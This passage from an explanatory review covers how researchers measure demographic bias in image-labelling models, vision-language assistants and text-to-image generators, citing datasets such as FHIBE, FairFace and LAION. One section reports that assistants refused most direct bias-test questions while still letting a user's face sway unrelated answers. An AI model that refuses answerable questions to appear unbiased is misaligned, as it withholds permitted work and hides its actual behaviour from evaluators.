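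If CLIP had no basis for choosing among 300 labels for a picture, each label would get a probability of 0.33%. A threshold of 0.5% is barely above that, so many of the extra labels were poor guesses. But random guesses wouldn't differ by gender in this way. A photo library that stored the low-ranking labels for searching might return a photo of a congresswoman when someone typed "housekeeper".

The researchers also tested CLIP with the labels that Google's, Amazon's and Microsoft's image services had returned for the same photographs. At the 4% threshold, CLIP attached words about hair and appearance more often to women, and "executive" and "doctor" more often to men. The only occupations it gave more often to women were "judge" and three kinds of television presenter. At the 0.5% threshold, the labels typical of men also included words about appearance, such as "suit" and "tie", but CLIP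 still rarely used the words typical of women for men.

A small change to the picture can also affect the label. *What does CLIP know about a red circle?* (2023) reports that drawing a red circle around each person in an ordinary photograph made CLIP more likely to choose "missing person" or "suspected murderer". The paper suggests that CLIP had learned from police footage and missing-person notices with people marked this way. This is a single illustration, but the effect could matter in ordinary use, since many people circle a face in a group photograph just to point out a friend.

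### Three fairness indicators for any vision model

OpenAI's tests depended on typed phrases, which most vision models at the time couldn't use. *Fairness Indicators for Systematic Assessments of Visual Feature Extractors* (Goyal, Romero-Soriano and colleagues, 2022) proposed standard tests for models that turn pictures into embeddings, whether or not they also handle text.

| Indicator | What it measures | What the tester needs |
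|---|---|---|
| Harmful labels | How often a person gets a non-human or crime-related label, by gender, age and skin tone | A model that predicts labels, or extra training to make it do so; pictures of people with known attributes; a list of which labels count as harmful |
| Geographical diversity | How often the model recognises household objects, by region and family income | A model that predicts labels; Dollar Street, a set of about 16,000 pictures from 289 homes in 54 countries |
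| Similarity between people | Whether a search for faces like a given one returns people of the same gender, by gender, age and skin tone | Only the embeddings; a set of faces to search with and another to search through |

In the similarity test, the tester takes a picture of a face, finds the *K* pictures with the most similar embeddings and calculates the share that show someone of the same gender. If nine of the ten nearest pictures to a woman's face show women, the score is 0.9. A lower average score for darker-skinned women than for lighter-skinned women would mean that the embeddings represent gender less reliably for darker-skinned women. The tester does not have to train a gender classifier, which others could misuse.

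The harmful-label test still depends on which labels people include and which they count as harmful. Goyal and colleagues sorted ImageNet's labels by hand and found only one related to crime, "prison", so a model using those labels could not label anyone a thief. They counted "dog" as harmful on close-ups of faces but not on pictures of whole scenes, where the person might be holding a dog.

They found that a model trained without labels on unfiltered internet pictures made fewer harmful errors, and had smaller gaps between groups, than models trained on ImageNet's labels. That comparison covers models from 2022 or earlier. They also warned that developers could tune a model to these small datasets, as with the parliamentarians' portraits.

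In *The Bias of Harmful Label Associations in Vision-Language Models*, Hazirbas, Sun and colleagues (2024) tested several leading models on more than 70,000 videos. The models were four to seven times more likely to give a harmful label to people with darker skin than to people with lighter skin. Larger models gave harmful labels with higher confidence, and models that did better on standard tasks didn't have smaller gaps between groups.

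### Where the test photographs come from

All these tests need pictures of people, with a record of each person's gender, age or skin tone. The main collections differ in how their pictures and records were obtained.

| Test set | Size | Source | Consent of the people pictured | Who assigned the demographic labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairFace | About 108,000 pictures | Mostly Flickr | No | Online workers, from appearance |
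| Casual Conversations, version 1 | 45,186 videos of 3,011 people | Participants in five US cities | Yes | Participants gave age and gender; annotators judged skin tone |
| Casual Conversations, version 2 | 26,467 videos of 5,567 people | Participants in seven countries | Yes | Participants gave age, gender and disability; annotators judged skin tone |
| FACET | About 32,000 pictures of 50,000 people | Pictures licensed from a third party | No | Annotators, from appearance |
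| FHIBE | 10,318 pictures of 1,981 people | Participants in 81 countries and areas | Yes, with a right to withdraw | Participants |

Testers treat the labels in a test set as the correct answers, so it matters who assigns them. If an annotator mistakes a short-haired woman for a man, a model that makes the same mistake is marked correct, and a model that labels her a woman is marked wrong. A test set labelled from appearance can therefore hide the errors that models make when they judge people by how they look.

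### How Sony AI built FHIBE

The Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) is the most thorough attempt so far to avoid these problems. Xiang, Andrews and colleagues (2025), most of them at Sony AI, describe it in *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*, published in *Nature*. Hutiri and Hoag (2025) give more details in the benchmark's datasheet, which follows the kind of question list Gebru and colleagues proposed.

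Sony hired data companies to recruit participants, who had to be adults and pass a short English test to show they could understand the consent form. Residents of mainland China, countries under US sanctions and four US states, including California and Texas, could not take part. Sony told the companies not to pay people for recruiting friends or help anyone through the sign-up, so that participants would not feel pushed or rushed.

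Participants could send up to ten photographs, including old ones. The companies had to pay at least the local minimum wage for the estimated time, and the median payment to the people pictured was 12 times that minimum. A participant can withdraw at any time and keep the money. Sony then removes the pictures, replaces them with similar ones if it can, and emails everyone who has downloaded the dataset to ask them to delete the old version. The consent form includes a warning that Sony can't undo research or software that already used the pictures.

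Participants reported their own age, pronouns, ancestry and skin tone, and details such as their hairstyle and what they were doing. Sony asked for ancestry instead of race, and for pronouns because people are more likely to share these publicly than their gender identity. Annotators recorded only what was visible in the picture, such as the outline of each body part. Bystanders hadn't consented, so Sony used an image generator to paint over them.

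Paying well may have attracted fraud. Sony removed 3,848 pictures because it suspected that the senders were not the people shown. The removed pictures more often showed older or lighter-skinned people. The companies offered more for groups that were hard to recruit, such as older people, which gave fraudsters a reason to send pictures of them. Staff then searched online by hand for photographs of 400 of the remaining 2,017 people and found photographs of 14. At that rate, a few dozen of the people Sony didn't check may have appeared online, though some could have posted the pictures themselves.

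### What FHIBE revealed about existing models

Xiang and colleagues used the pictures to test models on eight tasks, such as finding faces and checking whether two photographs show the same person. The models more often did best on people who were aged 18 to 29, had lighter skin or were of Asian ancestry, and worst on people who were over 50, had darker skin or were of African ancestry. But the pattern varied between models. One face detector did best on women of Asian ancestry with the lightest skin type, and another on women of African ancestry with the next lightest.

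The detailed labels helped explain some gaps. Face detectors were more reliable at finding people who use "she" than people who use "he", partly because one detector had trouble with bald heads. Models that match two photographs of a face did worse on people who use "she", whose hairstyles varied more from picture to picture. A developer could fix this by making the model less sensitive to hair, without collecting more women's faces.

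Models that detect people were more accurate for darker skin on FHIBE and for lighter skin on FACET. A company that used only one of these test sets could have concluded that its product favoured either group, depending on which set it chose. The researchers found that accuracy depended heavily on how much of the body was visible. Among FHIBE pictures that showed most of the body, one detector's accuracy did not differ significantly by skin tone.

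The researchers also tested CLIP and BLIP-2, an older model that answers questions about pictures. Given a choice of gendered and neutral descriptions, CLIP chose a neutral one for 69% of people who use "he" and 38% of people who use "she". They take this as a sign that CLIP treats men as the default person. CLIP also often got the gender wrong for people whose hair didn't fit the stereotype, such as men with long hair.

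CLIP linked people of African ancestry with outdoor scenes. This could mean that more of them had sent outdoor photographs, so the researchers blacked out the people and repeated the test. CLIP got better at recognising indoor scenes and worse at recognising outdoor ones, which suggests it had been using the person as a clue that the scene was outdoors.

BLIP-2 often gave answers such as "because she is a woman" when asked what made someone likeable. It sometimes answered questions about people's jobs with "prostitute", "drug dealer" or "thief". The researchers also asked what crime each person had committed, a question with no right answer, and BLIP-2 gave offensive replies more often for people of African or Asian ancestry and for people who use the pronoun "he". These results show that the dataset can expose stereotypes, but they are weak evidence about current assistants, which are much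 newer than either model.

### The price of consent

Sony paid about $308,500 for 28,703 photographs, or $10.75 each, and kept 10,318. Checking, legal work and a data platform cost roughly $450,000 more, bringing the total to about $74 per published picture, not counting the work of 25 researchers, engineers and managers. At $10.75 each, the 414 million pictures in LAION-400M would cost about $4.4 billion. A test set can be much smaller than a training dataset, so a large company could easily afford to get consent for the pictures in its tests, even if it couldn't do so for its training data.

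Scraped pictures are still more varied. On a measure of visual diversity, FHIBE scored 70, the second version of Casual Conversations 42 and FACET 94. People who photograph themselves for a project tend to stand in the middle of the frame, and many models did better on FHIBE than on scraped sets. A good result on FHIBE may therefore overstate how well a model would do on pictures of a crowded street. The dataset also contains few older people, and only 4.4% of its pictures come from Europe. The people in it fall into 1,234 combinations of age, pronouns, ancestry and skin tone, but half of these combinations have nine pictures or fewer, too few for a reliable error rate.

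Scraped test sets have problems that adding pictures doesn't solve. Their makers usually guess people's gender and race, and a model may have been trained on the same pictures, which makes the test too easy. Makers may also withdraw their datasets, as they had with seven of the 27 that Xiang and colleagues compared with FHIBE. Accurate labels matter more than extra pictures for comparing groups, so FHIBE is the better starting point. Testers can then use a more varied set to check whether the result holds in messier scenes.

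FHIBE's terms of use forbid using it to evaluate tools for law enforcement and certain high-risk tools in education and employment. This respects what participants agreed to, but it excludes some of the products whose biases could do the most damage.

### Assistants that refuse to judge people

Early tests of multimodal assistants, which are chatbots that accept pictures as well as text, asked directly whether someone in a photograph was, for example, a chief executive or a secretary. Many newer assistants decline to answer. Hirota, Boone and colleagues (2026), in *Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models*, tried 300 questions from each of four such tests. GPT-5 refused 49% to 97% of them, depending on the test, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused 81% to 100%.

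A refusal avoids the stereotype in that answer, but it doesn't show that the model has none. The researchers therefore attached a face from FairFace as if it were the user's own photograph and asked for something unrelated, such as a story about an imaginary person, an explanation of linear algebra or the answer to an exam question. None of the five assistants they checked for refusals declined these requests. If stories featured nurses more often for female users and mechanics more often for male users, the photograph had influenced the choice of occupation.

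They scored 20 models from 0, for no difference between groups, to 100.

| Model | Refusals on the four older tests | Story score, gender | Story score, race |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 49–97% | 14.5 | 16.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 81–100% | 21.6 | 17.7 |
| Gemma3-27B | 41–86% | 21.6 | 23.7 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 61–80% | 28.4 | 27.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 35–94% | 35.1 | 23.9 |

The four proprietary models averaged 19.0 on stories, and the 16 downloadable ones averaged 29.3. Hirota and colleagues suggest that the proprietary models scored lower because companies keep monitoring and correcting them after release, but they didn't test this explanation. Scores were much lower for explanations and exam questions, where the model has less freedom. GPT-5's exam scores of 0.50 for gender and 0.36 for race are small enough that they could be due to chance. A model's score on one task also poorly predicted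 its score on another, so a developer would need to test the tasks its customers use.

All of these models have since been superseded. The method shows that a face can influence an unrelated answer, but not how often this happens in ordinary use, because few people attach a portrait to a question about algebra. Testing newer models the same way would not remove this limitation.

### Changing only the face

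Other recent tests ask assistants to judge people. *Bias in the Picture* (2025) used 1,343 pairs of news photographs and questions, and found that cues about gender and occupation often led models to give stereotyped answers. But news photographs of men and women also differ in many other ways, such as clothes and surroundings, that could affect the answers. The paper also found that models whose answers stuck closely to what the picture showed weren't always less biased.

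Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos*, kept the surroundings the same. They took 48 photographs of people in six occupations and used an image generator to give each person ten different faces, covering five racial groups and two genders. They then showed models two versions of the same photograph and asked who appeared to earn more, who seemed better educated and whom they would feel safer approaching. They repeated each question with the pictures swapped and kept only consistent answers, so that the order of the pictures didn't affect the results.

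The models tended to choose men as the higher earners and women as safer to approach. Black women often lost the income comparison, and White men often won it. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the preferred group in each income comparison won about 93% of the time on average. Like the effect size in an association test, this percentage measures how consistent the preference is, not how large.

A salary task gives a better idea of how large the differences are. Models recommended a salary in dollars from a portrait and a short biography, and changing only the face could change the amount. The gaps between racial groups were largest for chief executives, where some models recommended much less for people who weren't White. In other occupations the gaps were smaller and could even reverse.

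The editing may have changed more than race and gender, for example by making someone look younger or less friendly. Chen and colleagues found similar patterns when they used other image editors on a multiple-choice version of the test, so a fault in one editor is unlikely to explain the results. They also caution that 48 source photographs can't represent workplaces in general. Anyone testing a pay tool this way should look at each occupation separately, because an average could hide pay that is too low for a group in one job and too high in another.

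## Tests of pictures made by text-to-image models, 2022–2023

When a model labels a photograph, a tester can compare the label with what the person in the photograph says about themselves. A generated picture of "an engineer" can't be checked this way because the engineer doesn't exist, and a single picture of a man isn't a mistake. Testers instead count who appears across many pictures. If a hundred pictures of engineers include no women, that suggests a stereotype. Researchers began counting this way in 2022, as Stable Diffusion and OpenAI's DALL·E 2 attracted millions of users.

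### The standard test

The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Write under-specified prompts, which leave a person's gender, race or age open. Most early testers used occupations, as in "a photo of the face of a chef".
2. Generate many pictures from each prompt. The model starts each one from different random noise, so the same prompt produces different people.
3. Record each person's apparent gender, skin tone or race, by hand or with an attribute classifier, and discard pictures that don't show a person clearly.
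4. Choose a reference distribution.
5. Calculate the gap between the pictures and the reference, and how much of it could be due to chance.

Suppose a tester generates 100 pictures of engineers and 96 show men, in a country where 16% of engineers are women. The table shows the gap by three measures.

| Measure | Against equal shares | Against the workforce |
|---|---|---|
| Women's share minus the target | 4 − 50 = −46 points | 4 − 16 = −12 points |
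| Average distance from the target across both genders | 0.46 | 0.12 |
| Sum of squared distances | 0.42 | 0.03 |

To allow for chance, the tester can calculate a margin of error from the share of women, *p*, and the number of pictures, *n*:

margin = 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*) = 1.96 × √(0.04 × 0.96 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.038

This gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.2% to 7.8% for the share of women the model would produce in the long run. The formula is rough when a group appears only four times. The Wilson interval is more reliable and runs from 1.6% to 9.8%. Both ranges are well below the 16% share of women in the workforce, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the gap. With only ten pictures, chance could explain it, since even a set with no women would be compatible with a long-run share of up to 28%.

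The interval covers only the luck of the draw. Classifier errors or a small change in the prompt could shift the result further.

### Occupations compared with the US workforce

Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues (2022), in *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale*, had Stable Diffusion generate 100 faces for each of ten occupations. They averaged the CLIP embeddings of photographs of people who had stated their own gender and race, with one average for each group. They then labelled each generated face with the group whose average was most similar. By this method, 99% of the software developers were white, compared with 56% in the US workforce, and every housekeeper, nurse and flight attendant was female.

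The results for kitchen jobs suggest that Stable Diffusion did more than exaggerate real imbalances. In the United States, cooks are more likely than chefs to be white, but the model depicted most chefs as white and most cooks as non-white. Chefs earn nearly twice as much as cooks, so the pictures matched the jobs' prestige more closely than the racial makeup of the people who do them.

These percentages depend on CLIP, which had to assign one of the available labels to every face, even ambiguous ones. Stable Diffusion also uses part of CLIP to process prompts, so the test isn't fully independent of the model. The researchers say the figures show how the model represents people, which may differ from what a viewer would see.

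In 2023 two Bloomberg reporters, Dina Bass and Leonardo Nicoletti, avoided this problem for gender by sorting pictures by hand. According to DeepLearning.AI's *Stable Biases*, a news summary of their analysis, they used Stable Diffusion to generate 300 pictures for each of 14 occupations and for each of the terms "inmate", "drug dealer" and "terrorist". Women appeared in 7% of the pictures of doctors and 3% of those of judges, although 39% of US doctors and 34% of US judges are women. Only one of the 300 engineers was a woman, compared with 14% in the workforce. With 300 pictures, the figure for judges has a margin of error of about two percentage points.

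Women were overrepresented in four occupations: cashier, dishwasher, housekeeper and social worker. All four were among the seven that the reporters had classed as low-paying. Bass told Marketplace in *Is AI more biased than humans?* (2023) that US job data was "not a perfect comparison", because the model had learned from pictures from around the world. That matters for small gaps, but the 3% figure for female judges would be accurate only for a country that had very few.

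### Equal shares and small samples

Cho, Zala and Bansal (2022), in *DALL-Eval*, compared three models with equal shares. They wrote 252 prompts, most of which combined "a person", "a man" or "a woman" with one of 83 occupations, and generated nine pictures from each. A model that answers questions about pictures identified the apparent gender, and other software estimated skin tone on a ten-step scale. Their measure is the mean absolute deviation, where *N* is the number of categories and *pᵢ* is the share of pictures in each:

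deviation = (1 ÷ *N*) × Σ |*pᵢ* − 1/*N*|

For two genders, this is the distance of the women's share from one half, so it ranges from 0 to 0.5. For ten skin tones, the maximum is 0.18, which occurs when every picture has the same tone.

| Model | Average share of women | Gender deviation | Skin tone deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| minDALL-E | about 38% | 0.198 | 0.169 |
| Karlo | about 39% | 0.355 | 0.171 |
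| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | about 29% | 0.362 | 0.170 |

minDALL-E and Karlo generated almost the same share of women overall, but Karlo separated the occupations much more sharply. All of its engineers were men and all of its library assistants were women. A tester who pooled the pictures from every occupation would have missed this, because the two skews largely cancel out.

Nine pictures are too few to take the gender scores at face value. They can't divide evenly between two genders, so even an unbiased model would score about 0.14 on average by chance. minDALL-E's 0.198 is only a little worse than that average, while Karlo and Stable Diffusion scored far above it.

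The three models mostly showed two skin tones from the middle of the scale and rarely showed very light or very dark skin. Cho and colleagues also found similar average tones for every occupation, which seems to conflict with the other studies. Bianchi and colleagues found race differences between occupations in the same version of Stable Diffusion, and Bloomberg found that more than 80% of the inmates in its images had one of the three darkest of six skin tones.

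The studies measured different things, which may explain the conflict. The software in *DALL-Eval* corrected for lighting. Bloomberg averaged the skin colour in each picture, so a dimly lit prison cell would make any face look darker. CLIP compared whole faces, including features such as hair. Lighting alone probably can't account for a figure above 80%, but a fair test would measure all the pictures the same way.

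### Grouping pictures without labelling people

In *Stable Bias*, Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues (2023) objected to assigning a gender or race to the imaginary people in generated pictures. They argued that viewers see social markers in a picture, but that nobody can determine a person's identity from appearance. Their method instead compares pictures with other pictures.

The researchers first generated 2,040 reference pictures with Stable Diffusion 1.4, Stable Diffusion 2 and DALL·E 2, using 68 prompts that combined words for ethnicity and gender, such as "a Black woman at work". They then converted the pictures into embeddings and used a program to group similar ones into 24 clusters. Finally, they generated pictures of people in 146 occupations and matched each picture to the closest cluster.

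One cluster contained 40.1% of the occupation pictures. Its reference pictures came mostly from prompts for white men and from prompts that gave no gender, so the models' pictures of an unspecified "person" looked much like their pictures of white men. The four main clusters associated with the word "woman" together contained 25.5%.

To compare the models with the US workforce, the researchers ranked the occupations by their share of female workers and divided them into fifths. The last three columns show the percentage of pictures in clusters associated with "woman".

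| Occupations | Women in the US workforce (%) | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Stable Diffusion 2 | DALL·E 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth with the fewest women | 7.5 | 8.5 | 5.3 | 1.4 |
| Next fifth | 26.5 | 15.2 | 14.9 | 2.8 |
| Middle fifth | 47.1 | 32.2 | 23.1 | 6.0 |
| Next fifth | 68.4 | 54.3 | 46.3 | 21.6 |
| Fifth with the most women | 86.8 | 83.0 | 78.3 | 56.3 |

Stable Diffusion 1.4 came close to the real share of women in occupations dominated by either men or women, but showed too few women in the more balanced ones. DALL·E 2 showed too few across the whole range. In Bianchi and colleagues' pictures of nurses and housekeepers, by contrast, women were overrepresented. Averages over about 30 occupations can hide such cases, and Bianchi and colleagues had picked some of their occupations because the real workforce was very unbalanced.

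Luccioni and colleagues calculated 95% intervals by repeatedly resampling their results. None of the margins for women exceeds 0.7 points, but the margins don't reflect the choice of 24 clusters. They also don't reflect that a cluster can contain pictures from prompts for women, men and non-binary people, so the percentage of pictures in "woman" clusters is not exactly the percentage of women. A separate count of gendered words in automatic captions ranked the three models in the same order, which makes the ranking more convincing than any one figure.

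The results for DALL·E 2 are harder to reconcile with other work. Luccioni and colleagues found that in occupations with the most Black workers (22.1% on average), only 4.5% of its pictures fell into clusters associated with "Black". Bianchi and colleagues had reported that DALL·E showed a range of skin tones and genders for occupations, which they attributed to OpenAI's safeguards, but they gave examples and no counts. Luccioni and colleagues couldn't tell whether OpenAI was altering their prompts or whether they were reaching the same model from one day to the next, so the two teams may in effect have tested different products.

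All these models are now obsolete. *BiasIG* (2026) tested eight models, including several later versions of Stable Diffusion, and found that all except the oldest showed women and men fairly evenly but still had little racial diversity.

### Prompts that name a group or counter a stereotype

When a prompt already says who should appear, testers look at how the model shows the person, since counting who appears would reveal nothing. Cho and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion for pictures of men and women in the same occupations. In the results, 35% of the men and 19% of the women wore suits, and a fifth of the men and none of the women wore ties.

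Bianchi and colleagues also found stereotypes in people's surroundings. Stable Diffusion showed "an American man with his car" with a shiny new car, but showed Ethiopian and Iraqi men with broken-down ones. Prompts for "an Ethiopian man" often produced people who looked malnourished. Pictures could suggest a nationality even when the prompt mentioned no people. Of the pictures of "a front door", 99% were more like the model's North American front doors than its Asian or African ones.

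The researchers then tried to avoid the stereotypes by changing their prompts. Adding "from diverse cultures" gave more varied software developers and flight attendants, but images of "a terrorist" still tended to show people who looked Middle Eastern. Most of the faces for "a white poor person" had dark skin, some with blue eyes. A prompt for an African man and his mansion produced a simple or broken-down house, although a Google image search could find a photograph that fitted the description.

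DALL·E made a similar error. Asked for "a disabled woman leading a meeting", it showed a visibly disabled woman listening to someone else, though it correctly showed a blonde woman leading one. Smith and colleagues describe the same kind of failure in later research, in which a prompt for a boy feeding a woman produced a woman feeding a boy. These tests avoid the argument over reference distributions because the prompt states what the picture should show.

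Bianchi and colleagues chose striking examples because, they argued, vivid cases make people take a risk seriously. The examples show that the failures happened but not how common they were. In a policy brief, *Demographic Stereotypes in Text-to-Image Generation* (2023), they nevertheless conclude that "we cannot prompt-engineer our way to a more just, equitable future". Their own results are more mixed, since rewording prompts helped with some occupations.

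### The dispute over amplification

Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, told Bloomberg that all AI models have biases representative of their training datasets. If Stable Diffusion only reproduced the skew in its data, this description would be accurate but would do little to excuse the bias. If it made the skew worse, something in the training or design would also need fixing. Comparing the model's pictures with the US workforce can't show which happened, because the training pictures may be more skewed than the workforce.

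Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, made the comparison directly, since Stable Diffusion had trained on LAION's public data. They searched the captions for 62 occupations and took 500 training pictures for each. They also generated 500 pictures for each occupation from each of four prompts, such as "a portrait photo of an engineer". CLIP classified gender in both sets, and the researchers kept only pictures with a single face and a confidence of at least 90%. For each occupation they compared the percentage of women in the generated pictures, *G*, with the percentage in the training pictures, *T*:

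amplification = |*G* − 50| − |*T* − 50|

Women made up 25% of the engineers in the training pictures and 10% of those in the generated ones, so the generated pictures were 15 points further from an even split (40 points rather than 25). The average difference across all the occupations and prompts was 12.57 points, which seemed to be clear evidence of amplification.

The researchers then noticed that captions, unlike the test prompts, often mention gender when it is unexpected. In the training data, 68% of the captions for female mechanics specified the mechanic's gender, compared with 30% of those for male mechanics. A test prompt such as "a photo of a mechanic" resembles the captions that don't mention gender, and those mostly accompany pictures of men.

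An invented example shows how large this effect can be. If 25 of 100 training pictures of mechanics show women, those percentages leave about 8 pictures of women and 52 of men with captions that don't mention gender. Women are then 13% of the pictures that most resemble the prompt, but 25% of the total. A model that reproduced the 13% exactly would seem to have amplified the bias.

Seshadri and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with more suitable captions. In one version they removed captions with gendered words. In another they used text embeddings to find the 500 captions most similar to each prompt, which also dealt with ambiguous words. "President", for example, had matched captions about heads of companies and clubs, while the model mostly drew heads of state.

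| Comparison | Average amplification (points) |
|---|---|
| Random captions that mention the occupation | 12.57 |
| Captions without gendered words | 8.66 |
| Captions most similar to the prompts | 6.76 |
| Captions most similar to the prompts, without gendered words | 4.35 |
| Training captions used as the prompts | 0.68 |
| Training captions without gendered words used as the prompts | 2.05 |

The figure of 0.68 is the least informative because many of those captions specified a gender, and the model drew that gender 98% of the time. The 2.05 better reflects what the model drew when prompts used the same text as in training but did not specify a gender.

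About a third of the original 12.57 points remained after Seshadri and colleagues matched the captions to the prompts. The remainder varied with the prompt's wording, from 1.11 points for "a photo of the face of" to 8.72 for "a portrait photo of". The face result was small enough to be due to chance, but the portrait result was not. The researchers could not identify the cause. One possible cause is the CLIP text encoder, which had learned its own associations from private data.

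The matching could also have overcorrected. The researchers acknowledge that the embeddings they used to find similar captions may themselves be biased. If those embeddings placed "engineer" close to captions about men, the matching would have picked out more images of male engineers and made the model's output look closer to the training data than it was.

The correction changes the explanation for the skew more than its effect on users. Someone who asks for an engineer still gets a woman 10% of the time, even though 25% of the engineers in the dataset are women. The uncorrected figure describes that drop accurately and is misleading only as evidence that the model exaggerated what it had learned. Smith and colleagues use it that way in their 2026 survey, citing the drop as an example of amplification without mentioning the correction. *How I Met Your Bias* (2025) is more careful. Its researchers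 considered the bias in LAION's data too hard to estimate for this purpose, so they measured how Stable Diffusion's bias changed with its generation settings.

If captions cause part of the skew, developers could reduce it by rewriting the captions to resemble the prompts people use, without collecting new pictures.

### Equal shares, real proportions or variety

Testers can measure amplification without deciding what the pictures should show, but they have to decide this before they can say whether a model passes a test. They have proposed three kinds of standard.

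The argument for equal shares starts from the fact that the people in the pictures are imaginary. The word "engineer" doesn't specify a gender, and Cho and colleagues chose occupations that they thought "should not be related to a specific gender or skin tone". Generated pictures also end up in advertisements and school presentations. Bass worried that people who never see themselves in a job may feel that they don't belong there, and a model that reproduced today's workforce would keep giving them that impression. By this standard, a model that shows 16 women among 100 engineers fails even if that share matches the workforce.

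Equal shares are simple to apply, but the target for each group depends on how many groups are listed. Each should make up 33% of the pictures if there are three racial categories, but 14% if the tester uses FairFace's seven. A tester can therefore change the target for Black people by choosing a different list, without giving any argument about what is fair. The *Text-to-Image Representativity Fairness Evaluation Framework* (2024) uses equal shares by default but lets an auditor replace them.

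Supporters of real-world proportions can reply that pictures inform people as well as encourage them. Smith and colleagues cite user studies in which skewed pictures changed people's beliefs about how common a group was. If so, a reader who always saw equal numbers of male and female engineers might conclude that the profession no longer had an imbalance. Judged by real-world proportions, 50 women among 100 engineers is therefore also a failure. This standard can be hard to meet. Smith and colleagues report that only 8 of the 43 occupations studied in *Social Biases through the Text-to-Image Generation Lens* (2023) fell within 5% either side of the US workforce figures.

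This standard helps show whether a model exaggerates existing inequalities. *Bias in Generative AI* (Zhou, Abhishek and colleagues, 2024) compared three image generators with both labour statistics and Google's image results, and found stronger bias against women and African Americans in the generators than in either. But the statistics have to measure the same thing as the test. The US statistics used in *Stable Bias* include only two genders. They also record race, while Bloomberg measured skin colour, and its reporters warned against comparing the two.

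The remaining option is to ask for variety without setting exact proportions. It suits a prompt like "a happy couple", for which Stable Diffusion produced only couples who appeared to be a man and a woman. A complete absence of gay couples looks like a failure, even though hardly anyone would demand that they make up half the results. Luccioni and colleagues built a tool that can show such uniformity by blending all the faces for an occupation into one image, which is sharp if the faces were much alike and blurred if they varied. Some developers have used entropy, a measure of how evenly results are spread, for a similar purpose.

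*PopAlign* (2024) distinguishes diversity in general from a fair mix of genders or races. Pictures of a hundred male engineers with different clothes, poses and backgrounds are diverse in the general sense, but all show men. To detect this, a tester has to name the characteristics that should vary and decide how much variation is enough, which amounts to setting a loose target.

The table applies all three standards to the invented engineers, with arbitrary limits.

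| Women among 100 engineers | Equal shares (45 to 55 women) | Workforce (11 to 21 women) | Variety (at least 10 of each gender) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| 16 | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| 50 | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| 84 | Fails | Fails | Passes |

The set with four women fails every test, and so would Stable Diffusion's pictures of judges and engineers in the Bloomberg analysis. The choice of standard therefore made little difference for the worst early results, but it matters more as models improve. In the occupations with the most women, Stable Diffusion 1.4 was already within four points of the workforce, which is a good result if pictures should match the workforce and a bad one if they should show equal numbers of men and women. It seems sensible to choose the standard based on what the pictures are for. There are reasons for a recruitment leaflet to show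 equal numbers, while an illustration of who works in engineering today should be accurate.

Some prompts don't fit any of these standards. Nizam and Davis built a system that looks up real proportions where it can and otherwise defaults to equal shares of six skin types. They give "someone living in poverty" as an example of a prompt that would get equal shares. Bianchi and colleagues object to generating "the face of a poor person" at all, because poverty isn't visible in a face. Equal shares would stop the model from showing most poor people as Black, but the model would still be making up what a poor person's face looks like.

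## What developers tested and published before release, 2022–2026

Before outsiders had access to Stable Diffusion, only its developer could have counted how many of the engineers in its images were women. Since 2022, OpenAI and Google have published some of their own tests in model cards, or in system cards, which cover a whole product, including its filters and any changes it makes to prompts. The 2019 proposal for model cards recommended reporting results separately for different groups of people, but it set no standard test for image generators, so the companies have chosen what to count and whether to publish the result.

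### The preview of DALL·E 2

In February 2022, OpenAI invited 23 outside researchers to look for flaws in DALL·E 2, a practice developers call red teaming. According to Vox's *A new AI draws delightful and not-so-delightful images* (2022), one of the researchers' main suggestions was to give the model only to trusted users at first. OpenAI initially gave access to about 400 staff, board members, and selected academics and artists.

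OpenAI published a document on the model's risks when the preview began in April. Vice's *The AI That Draws What You Type Is Very Racist* reported that in OpenAI's examples, the prompt "CEO" produced only men who looked white, while "nurse" and "personal assistant" produced women. A WIRED article excerpted by Machine Learning Times adds that early tests found overly sexualised pictures of women. OpenAI called its analysis preliminary and offered no solution.

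These examples showed, before the public could use DALL·E 2, that the model had a problem, but not how large the problem was. Helen Ngo, a researcher affiliated with Stanford University, told Vox that the field had no standard measurements of bias, so there was no agreed test for judging the model. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's head of policy research, said much of the work consisted of "being transparent and upfront with users about the remaining limitations". He also said some of his colleagues were keen to release the model because competitors were catching up.

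### How a filter removed women

Some of the skew came from an attempt to make the model safer. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* describes how the company used classifiers to remove violent and sexual pictures from the training dataset. OpenAI set the classifiers to remove too much rather than too little, because it could add pictures later but couldn't easily undo a picture's effect on a trained model. The classifiers removed about 5% of the dataset, most of it harmless.

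To test the effect of filtering, OpenAI trained two versions of GLIDE, an earlier image generator, with the same settings, one on the unfiltered data and one on the filtered data. For the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered version produced more images of men than women, and the filtered version produced almost only men. Filtering had also reduced the frequency of "woman" in the captions by 14% and of "man" by 6%. OpenAI suggested that the original pictures might show women in sexualised contexts more often, and that the classifiers might be biased too.

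The caption counts imply a fairly small overall shift. If the two words had been equally common at first, "woman" would have gone from 50% of the total to about 48% (86 ÷ (86 + 94)). That seems too small a change to explain the loss of nearly all the female chief executives. Perhaps the filter removed an unusually large share of the women in business pictures, or training exaggerated the change, but the published word counts aren't enough to tell.

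To compensate, OpenAI gave more weight in training to the remaining pictures that resembled those the filter had removed. In its example, a dataset has 100 pictures each of cats and dogs, and a filter removes 50 of the cats and 75 of the dogs. Counting each of the 25 remaining dogs twice restores the balance.

In a real dataset, nobody has to list the features that need correcting. OpenAI trained a further classifier to guess whether a picture came from the unfiltered or the filtered dataset, and used its answer to set the weight:

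weight = P(unfiltered | picture) ÷ P(filtered | picture)

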